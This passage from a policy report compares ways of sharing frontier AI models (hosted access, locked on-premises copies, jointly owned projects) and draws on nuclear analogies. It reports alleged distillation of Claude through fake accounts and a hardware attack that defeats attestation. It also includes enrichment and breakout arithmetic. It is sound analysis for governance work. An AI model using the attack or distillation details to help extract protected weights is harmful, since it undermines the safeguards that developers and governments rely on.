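The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training. It says Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research, for example to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models. Still, if even 1 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges from May to July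 were useful, they would provide about twice as many examples as DeepSeek used in 2025.

OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to Congress in February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including Z.AI, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

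China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that everyone uses and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in a commercial matter. None of the three companies accused in February had replied by the time TechInformed covered the story, and in September Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

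The charge of double standards has some force. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. American developers also face many accusations of training on other people's work without permission. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so using it doesn't require false identities or stolen payment cards. In its reply, the ministry defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts.

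Outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports chip export controls. The agencies' advisory might have served as an independent check, but its dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025, well before that period ended.

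I would still expect the basic claim to be true, since several American developers reported it separately and the incentive is obvious.

It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Just Security says only that their efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a weaker claim than the agencies make. A student model still needs its own basic training, and Anthropic itself says distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

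Distillation makes hosted access less safe than it looks, because the owner can close an account but can't erase what a student model has already learned. The student model is also unlikely to have the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the saved exchanges barely cover those subjects. Developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations, so the owner has no suspicious account to close.

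Limiting a model to vetted partners seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by September. But the agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which is publicly available and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Moonshot may therefore have obtained part of what the restrictions on Mythos were meant to protect.

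### Locked copies on a partner's premises

A compromise between hosted access and a plain copy is to store the weights in the partner's building, with encryption and other controls that keep the partner from reading them. The partner's secret files never leave its network, and the developer does not hand over a usable copy of the weights.

Several governments already use proprietary models on isolated systems. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that is disconnected from the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Google sells its Gemini models on servers in the customer's own data centre that never need to connect to Google. In August 2025 it named three Singaporean government agencies among the first customers, so the weights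 of closed American models have already gone to foreign government sites. NATO's communications agency ordered the same kind of isolated Google cloud that November.

Google's version relies on guards, sealed rooms, contracts and "confidential computing", a feature of recent processors. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Before receiving the decryption key, the machine has to prove that it is running approved software, a step called attestation.

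A host with physical control of the server can get around this protection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys used for attestation, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The chip makers replied that their technology is not designed to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but much less reassuring when the building's owner is the possible attacker.

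Isolation also prevents the developer from seeing the requests. Anthropic noticed the alleged distillation because the traffic passed through its servers. A partner with a locked copy on a closed network could query the model continuously and train another model on the answers, unless the developer's software limited the volume or its staff checked local records.

Ending access is also harder, because the developer can't send a shutdown command to a machine with no outside connection. The developer could issue keys that expire, so the model would stop working unless someone brought a new one. But the partner would then depend on regular deliveries, and could lose access as suddenly as foreign users of Claude did in June 2026.

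### RAND's five levels of security

The security a partner's site needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND's 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
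| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. Giving a partner a copy conflicts with the first recommendation and usually the second. The report also advises developers to limit how much data can leave those systems, prepare for disloyal employees, and hire outsiders to try to steal the weights. According to the report, level 5 was not yet possible, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

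Developers' public claims fall well short of that. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard, close to level 3, that it said should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. These are targets and don't show what Google has achieved. xAI said in August 2025 that it could protect its models from motivated thieves who weren't working for a state.

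These are mostly the companies' own assessments, so they should be treated with some caution. Even if they are accurate, the weights are still exposed to the states that would most want them. A classified government site may protect weights from outsiders better than the developer's own offices do, and moving weights to Los Alamos may have made them harder for a foreign spy to reach. Sending them to an ally with weaker vetting would make them easier to reach, as happened with Urenco's designs when FDO gave Khan access to them.

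A locked copy does keep the partner away from the developer's training methods. In a follow-up report in July 2026, RAND listed 44 ways to steal such "algorithmic insights". It found the insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. RAND thought most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels.

### American bombs in Europe

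The United States has long kept weapons on allies' soil that the allies cannot use by themselves. Outside experts estimate that about 100 American nuclear bombs are stored at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops hold the bombs in peacetime. In a war, some of the host countries' aircraft would carry them, but only after the American president authorised their use. American officials hoped that a role in nuclear planning and use would make allies, above all West Germany, less likely to want their own bombs.

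Early controls on American nuclear weapons in Europe were weak. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found allied fighters on alert with American bombs already loaded, guarded by a single young American with a rifle. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. The lock blocks the arming system until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the bomb after several wrong attempts. Engineers build the lock deep into the weapon, so a thief would have to take the bomb apart to bypass it. A state with enough time and skill might still recover the uranium or plutonium.

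The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 showed why both guards and locks matter. Turkish authorities cut the outside power supply to the Incirlik air base, where experts believed around 50 American bombs were stored, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. No bomb is known to have been in danger, but the host government could have surrounded the American guards. If it had, locks on the bombs would at least have given the United States time to respond.

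A locked copy of a model borrows both ideas. Encryption is the lock, and the developer's employees could be the guards. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has examined whether countries could share "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing a locked model would raise a similar problem, because the partner would want to inspect the lock for hidden surveillance or a secret off switch, while the developer would be reluctant to explain how the lock works.

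The comparison between locked bombs and encrypted weights fails mainly because they are used differently. A bomb can deter an enemy while it stays locked. A model is useful only while it is running, so the key has to be inside the machine whenever the model is in use, within reach of the host's engineers. Guards will also notice if a bomb disappears, but a host that breaks the encryption once can copy the weights and leave the original running, and the developer may never find out. The stolen weights can then run on as many chips as the thief has, whereas a state that seizes a bomb gets only that bomb.

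## Plans for a jointly owned frontier AI project

A partner with a locked copy of someone else's model still depends on the owner for keys, corrections and the next version. Some researchers have proposed that governments avoid this by training a frontier model together and owning it jointly. This idea is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built together because they could not afford the largest particle accelerators separately. People use the name for very different things, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five separate concepts behind it. CERN's own AI project is much narrower. In October 2026, CERN agreed with Mistral to build a model of particle collisions, with no published budget or timetable, according to Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build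 Flare*.

### Who would hold the weights

The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023 could buy access from existing developers, or pay them to adapt their systems, instead of training its own models. It would pass the benefits on to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, and they want tight limits on moving the weights. Most members would therefore have something close to hosted access. They also propose that the Collaborative defend against dangerous AI, for example by fixing flaws in critical infrastructure, but admit that a model good enough for this would carry an exceptional risk of misuse.

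In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The United States would host and guard the computing clusters. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the US government to refuse any in which it could be outvoted, so it would probably consult its allies and then decide. He bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies joined one of three tiers and received technology, contracts and aircraft according to what they paid.

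The partnership could host the trained model centrally, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access domestically. Belfield compares the second option to a central uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that the licensees did not copy the weights or fine-tune the model to give it dangerous abilities.

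*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for "AI bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI talent and resources but too little money and computing power to stay at the frontier alone. The project would have a few core facilities, but not one for every member. The paper leaves the handling of the model weights to the founding governments, which could license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly, or combine these options. For illustration, it assumes licensing, with rights either equal for all members or proportional to their contributions.

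This unsettled choice largely determines how far the project would spread dangerous capabilities, since an open release would reach even states the founders had excluded. The Blueprint also counts it as a benefit that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to keep the technology from others. That difficulty would help poor countries gain access, but it would also raise the risk of proliferation.

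None of these proposals includes a rule for what a departing member may take with it. Belfield assumes that allies could withdraw, but he doesn't address the weights they already hold. The Urenco treaty at least kept a departing member bound to secrecy and peaceful use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a plan for cooperation between Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, comes closest to an exit rule. Members would get rights in proportion to their contributions, and would lose access to shared models and subsidised computing if they stopped contributing. Cutting off access could work for a hosted model, but it would not stop a former member from running a copy it already had.

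| Proposal | Who decides | Where the weights would be | Who could use the model | What happens when a member leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Open | With the Collaborative, under tight limits | Members and poorly served countries | No rule |
| Belfield | The US government, after consulting allies | In the United States, and perhaps with licensees abroad | Users in member countries | It may withdraw; no rule on copies |
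| Abecassis and colleagues | Members, through appointed managers | For the founders to decide | Licensees, members or everyone | No rule |
| Brookings | A supermajority, on major allocations | Open | Contributors, according to their share | It loses access to shared models and computing |

### Training one model in several countries

A joint project needs a very large number of chips, and until recently they had to be close together. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group uses its own batch of text to calculate how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, every exchange involves about 800 gigabytes. If the groups exchange results every second, each site needs a connection of about 6,400 gigabits a second, which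 engineers can provide inside a building but not easily between countries.

In late 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which makes these exchanges rare. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a few hundred steps without contacting the others. Site i ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
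3. The sites share how far their copies have moved, average the changes and update the common weights:

θ_new = θ − η × (1/M) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

4. Every site loads the new weights and starts again.

M is the number of sites, and η controls the size of the update. If η is 1, the new weights are the average of all the copies. The real method also carries over part of the previous update, which helps the training settle. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the 800 gigabytes have to travel only once every 500 seconds. That takes about 13 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of a long-distance fibre link.

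However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. Experiments so far suggest the loss is small. *Towards a Distributed Free Lunch* describes an improved version that exchanges only part of the weights at a time, lets the sites keep training during exchanges, and compresses the data. With models of around a billion weights, it reached similar quality using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that the method's results change predictably as models grow. Douillard (2026) describes a later DeepMind version in which "islands" of chips do not wait for each other, so a fault at one site need not stop the rest.

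AI companies already spread single training runs over several data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The companies probably do this to get enough electricity, since the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Each company directs all of its own sites, but a run across several countries would also need governments, grid operators and data-centre owners to agree on priorities for months at a time. Experiments with small models cannot test whether they could sustain that agreement.

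DiLoCo also affects who holds the weights, because each site trains a whole copy of the model. A run spread over five countries therefore puts the complete model in all five before anyone has signed a licence. The project could encrypt the copies, though a host with physical control of the machines may be able to get around the encryption. It could also divide the model's layers among the sites so that no site has them all, but the sites would then have to exchange data for every batch, which would bring back much of the need for fast connections.

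Belfield preferred a single location to a cluster spread over several countries. He objected that distributed training is slower, citing a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train. Newer methods have weakened that objection. He also objected that multiple sites are harder to secure and harder for outsiders to monitor, and both of these objections still apply.

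### How much computing power Europe could pool

*Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for RAND by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), examines whether distributed training would help Europe reach the frontier. It considers three obstacles: electricity, politics and chips.

They expect that spreading the data centres across several sites will help most with electricity. Utilities are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one multi-gigawatt site, and applications for grid connections can go through several national queues at once. Data centres that can reduce their demand at busy times may also free up grid capacity. The politics become easier too, because more countries get a data centre, and the EU can build on EuroHPC, its existing organisation for joint supercomputing.

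Distributed training does not add chips. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and the United States about 1.4 million. With all confirmed and likely projects, Europe would have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe would go from about an eleventh of the American total to about a sixth, but the absolute gap would be more than twelve times as large.

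At 40 per cent of peak speed, 123,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. Belfield expected the leading models of about 2025 to need between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Europe's chips could therefore have trained a model of that generation if the sites had worked together as a single cluster and every company and university using the chips had stopped using them for three months. The second condition is unrealistic, so a joint project would need new chips or a firm claim on planned ones.

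Andersson Lipcsey and Negele base their findings on published research, expert interviews and estimates of computing and power needs. They do not claim to have shown that European sites can train a frontier model together. Some basic facts are still missing, so they recommend surveys of Europe's spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre. They also recommend clearer rules on moving training data between EU countries. They say Europe lags chiefly because it lacks capital, which distributed training does not provide. The European think tank interface doubts that a shortage of computing power is the main problem.

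Distributed training might make a European frontier model possible, but it would not give Europe an advantage over American companies, which can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### What joint ownership could buy

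Abecassis and colleagues think that countries without frontier models face a choice between dependency and weakness. If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, worsen the service or end it. If they hold back from using the models, their economies and armed forces fall behind. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues warned that access could be cut off completely. Seven months later, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign users.

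Open-weight models are the obvious cheaper alternative. The Blueprint objects that licences can restrict military use, and that governments will probably stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. It says in one place that open models lag by more than six months, but in another that some trail by only three months in certain abilities. A government would want to know which figure is right before spending billions to close the gap.

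Their economic argument is stronger. Training a model costs the same for one country as for twenty, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Members could therefore split the training bill and each pay for their own use. They project that the most expensive training run will rise from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the most expensive cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extend past growth rates, and they advise treating them with caution.

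Staying at the frontier costs much more than one run and one cluster, because a developer also has to pay for failed experiments and for new hardware every year or two. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. That is nearly twenty times the Blueprint's 2028 figures for one run and one cluster combined.

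Joint ownership could also give more governments a say over safety. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. He reasons that partners would need to know when a training run starts, how long it lasts and how much computing power it uses, so one leader could not easily build or use a dangerous model in secret. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

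His plan would give allies very little formal power, though. A government that objected to an unsafe release could only complain, or leave and lose its access. Britain had stronger formal rights under the Quebec Agreement and still lost its access to American research. The Blueprint would give members a real share of control over their own model, but no say over OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Access in return for commitments

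Access could also be an incentive for restraint. Ho and colleagues suggest using it to draw states into common rules, which could include limits on military AI. Belfield proposes a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Members would promise not to use them for excessively risky training runs.

Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, set out a similar bargain in his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of nuclear aid. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use export controls to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing resources such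 as chips, sharing access to models, and sharing the money made from AI. Sharing chips carries a much greater proliferation risk than sharing money, because the recipient might use them to train its own model, whereas a payment gives it no dangerous capability directly.

These schemes copy the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's fuel bank likewise supplies only countries that accept inspection. As with chip sales, the schemes work only while the supplier still has something to withhold.

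The recipient's promise also has to be worth something. A country that could never afford a frontier model gives up nothing by agreeing not to build one, although its promise to police misuse on its territory may still be useful. The United States and China, whose restraint would matter most, don't need anyone else's model. The bargain is most likely to change decisions in countries such as France, Japan or South Korea, which could, with great effort, build a model fairly close to the frontier. After the Claude order of June 2026, they would want better guarantees than one American administration can give. They might find it easier to trust a supplier controlled by several governments, if no single member could order a cut-off.

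### Another developer, and more sites to guard

A joint project can reduce or increase the number of frontier developers. Belfield wants his partnership to absorb the others over time. It would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and the number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one. He accepts that this would concentrate power and could slow innovation. The Blueprint would instead add a developer that aims to track the frontier "or even surpass" it. The extra competition could put more pressure on safety testing.

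The Blueprint answers that its project would not have to earn profits and so could take more care. It also expresses hope that researchers who are uneasy about secretive companies would move to a responsible public project, and that companies would then improve their practices to keep staff. This might happen, but the Blueprint also warns governments that the window for action is closing, which is the sort of pressure that leads developers to cut corners.

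An open release would be more dangerous. Leicht's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast discusses a scenario in which allied democracies publish a model four months behind the American frontier. American defenders would then have four months to protect against each new dangerous ability before terrorists and hostile states had it too. American developers would also have only four months to sell each model before a free rival appeared, so Washington would have two reasons to oppose the project.

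Security would be difficult even if the weights stayed secret. Belfield writes that to protect the project against state spies, staff would have to undergo intrusive vetting of their finances and private lives, and would need permission to travel to conferences. They would work in windowless rooms without personal phones or ordinary office software. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow down research. Such restrictions fit badly with the Blueprint's aim of attracting scientists through openness and a shared mission. The Blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left those countries for well-paid jobs in California, and it does not show how many would return, or pass a security check if they did.

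Members would also keep what their engineers learned. The Blueprint notes that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than on patents, and it proposes that members share the secrets they develop together. A country could therefore leave with engineers who know how to train a frontier model, even if it had never been allowed to copy the weights. Urenco's members kept their expertise in much the same way, but a country that left an AI project would need an enormous number of chips to use what it had learned.

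### Leverage over the United States

A project without the United States would still depend on American technology. The Blueprint states in a note that sufficient computing power in practice means American-made chips, and it assumes continued access to them. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) warns that the US government is assembling the legal tools to cut off access to frontier AI infrastructure.

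Brookings expects the United States to react. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use its military alliances to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that countries cannot take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter's immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a joint model built by allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

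Allies have some leverage. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan makes most of the chips and South Korea makes much of the memory. Belfield thinks these countries could threaten to put their resources into a project of their own, which might persuade Washington to include them in its project. He doubts they would carry out the threat, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. Brookings advises against using their supply-chain positions as a threat.

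In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) see more value in such leverage. They sort possible futures by how quickly AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. They treat a joint frontier model as one strategy among several. They think a strong position in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful when progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States would then have the most reason to restrict access.

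Judged by their two variables, any joint frontier model is hard to justify if the gap is small, because open-weight models then meet most needs. A joint model would be very valuable if the gap is large and growing, but the members would have to catch up with companies that are pulling further ahead. The project makes the most sense when the gap is large enough to matter but about $500 billion could still close it.

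Brookings recommends a more modest plan. It includes shared training runs but concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the AI than about its price. Members would adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where this was safe, and governments would promise to buy the results. Airbus had binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had neither and never produced a rival to the American providers.

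Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises middle powers to develop weaker models of their own and buy the best ones from several suppliers. After the June cut-off, Leicht's *The Moonshot* took the idea of allied frontier development more seriously but called the existing debate "unserious" because nobody was offering enough money or planning for American pressure and opposition from voters. The two positions are compatible if the first, cheaper approach is meant for governments unwilling to pay for frontier development.

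### What governments have committed

No government is publicly known to have committed money or chips to a jointly owned frontier model. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, it will be a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of states. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

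The governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of AI chip time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all the time. If the chips were H100s, a year's allocation would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the bottom of the range that Belfield expected for a single leading model of 2025. The laboratory would also divide the time among many projects, such as models of the physical world and tools for scientific research, so it is not an attempt to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

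Larger sums are available for European data centres. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of EU and national money, Brookings reports. Each should hold at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to interface. The Blueprint assumed such sites would be available by 2027, but the first are now due around mid-2028. A joint project could rent or reserve some of these chips, but this would need a separate agreement among governments that are still competing to host the sites.

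The seven founders of the Paris laboratory have not yet decided how it will license its models or whether it will publish their weights.

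## Control after hand-over: uranium, chips and weights compared

A supplier's control after a transfer depends heavily on what it has handed over. The governments behind the Paris laboratory could lend it chips and later take them back, but if the laboratory publishes a model's weights, nobody will be able to withdraw them. Governments have practised this kind of control longest with uranium.

### The compute-uranium analogy

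In an appendix to their paper on computing power, Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models, some of which may be dangerous. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them. Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging because governments have used accounting, inspections and export rules to keep nuclear risks more or less under control for decades.

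The comparison between uranium and chips is inexact, as those who draw it admit. Uranium is the material that a centrifuge enriches, whereas a chip is equipment that processes data. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On this reading, the American chip deals in the Gulf resemble exports of centrifuges more than exports of reactor fuel, although chips have far more harmless uses than centrifuges do.

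In the nuclear analogy, trained weights would correspond to enriched uranium, but nobody can copy uranium. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training and needs only moderate expertise to use the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before dangerous weights become widely available, whereas governments developed the nuclear rules piecemeal, often after a crisis such as India's nuclear test.

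AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear analogy altogether. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the commentary argues that chips do not, because smugglers have taken many of them to China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. It also argues that a first bomb changes a country's position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. It recommends modelling AI governance on ordinary standards bodies instead, like those for aviation and telecommunications.

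Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs, but they think nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use that AI lacks. A power station can run on fuel far below bomb grade, while a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They add that private companies do most of the work in AI: in 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

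Nuclear technology is harder to control than these critics suggest. Uranium ore is common enough that India could fuel its CIRUS reactor from its own supplies, so the bottleneck is enrichment, and enriching uranium for power stations takes most of the separative work needed to make it usable in a bomb. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whereas no instrument gives a comparable reading of what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough guide.

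Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI, replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, for example, it helps to know why. That suggests comparing specific properties rather than arguing over whether AI is "like" nuclear technology.

### What a supplier can still control

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
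| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enrichment needs a specialised plant | A very small share of all chips | Expensive to train, almost free to copy |
| Suppliers | Few enrichment companies; 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | One to three companies at some steps | Few frontier developers, but more that publish weights |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced chip industry | Takes minutes |
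| Effect of use | A reactor uses up its fuel | Chips wear but can run for years | None |
| Ageing | Negligible over a human lifetime | Newer chips overtake them within years | The file does not decay, but newer models overtake it |
| Remote disabling | Impossible | Possible in principle | Only for a locked copy that needs new keys |

Suppliers can refuse a first sale of chips more easily than one of nuclear equipment, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominate the most advanced steps of chipmaking. Controls could also leave ordinary electronics alone, since data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. AI Frontiers expects the concentration of supply to be temporary, because controls give other countries a strong incentive to build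 their own supply chains.

After delivery, however, uranium fuel gives the supplier more influence than chips do. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while a data centre needs new chips mainly to keep up with competitors. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, four years after a $1 billion cluster is built, a competitor could match its computing power for $250 million.

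Of the three, weights give the supplier the least influence after hand-over. They need no fuel or spare parts, and a copy does not degrade with age. Newer models may make it commercially worthless, but it keeps whatever ability it had to help attack old, unpatched computer systems.

### Breakout with uranium

The work of enrichment follows from the physics of separating the two isotopes and does not depend on the machine. If an enrichment plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, known as tails, the separative work is

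SWU = P × V(xₚ) + T × V(xₜ) − F × V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the product, tails or feed. Because no uranium disappears, F = P × (xₚ − xₜ) / (x_f − xₜ), and T = F − P.

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. At 90 per cent enrichment, that means 27.8 kilograms of uranium. To produce it, a plant needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 separative work units (SWU), assuming it leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the tails.

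If the plant has already made 5 per cent enriched uranium for power stations, it needs about 580 kilograms of it and only about 1,200 more SWU to make enough material for a bomb. Over three-quarters of the work is already done, because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while 5 per cent enriched uranium has only 19.

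The share depends on how much uranium-235 remains in the leftover uranium, or tails, from the second step. The figure of over three-quarters assumes tails as rich as natural uranium, so the plant could reuse them as feed. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, Holdren assumes tails of 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in both steps and a product enriched to 93 per cent, and calculates a share of 71 per cent. For uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran had before the strikes of June 2025, he puts the share at 97 per cent.

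Breakout time is the enrichment work required divided by the plant's capacity. Holdren cites estimates that Iran, before the strikes, could perform 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. At that rate, it would have needed about three to five weeks to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, four to seven days from 5 per cent uranium, and less than a day from 60 per cent.

These times leave out several steps. Engineers would have to rearrange the cascades, turn the gas into metal and build the weapon. Holdren says respectable estimates of the time to make a weapon from the material range from a month to a year. A state that wanted to enrich in secret would also need another plant, and even detailed estimates such as those from Iran Watch leave out the time to build one and install the centrifuges. The calculation is therefore most useful when a government already has a plant and no longer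 minds being detected.

### Breakout with chips

For a host that seizes a data centre, the time to train a model is

t = C / (N × r × u),

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 of them need about 146 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 500,000 need about 29 days. That amount of training compute lies within the range that Belfield expected for the leading models of about 2025.

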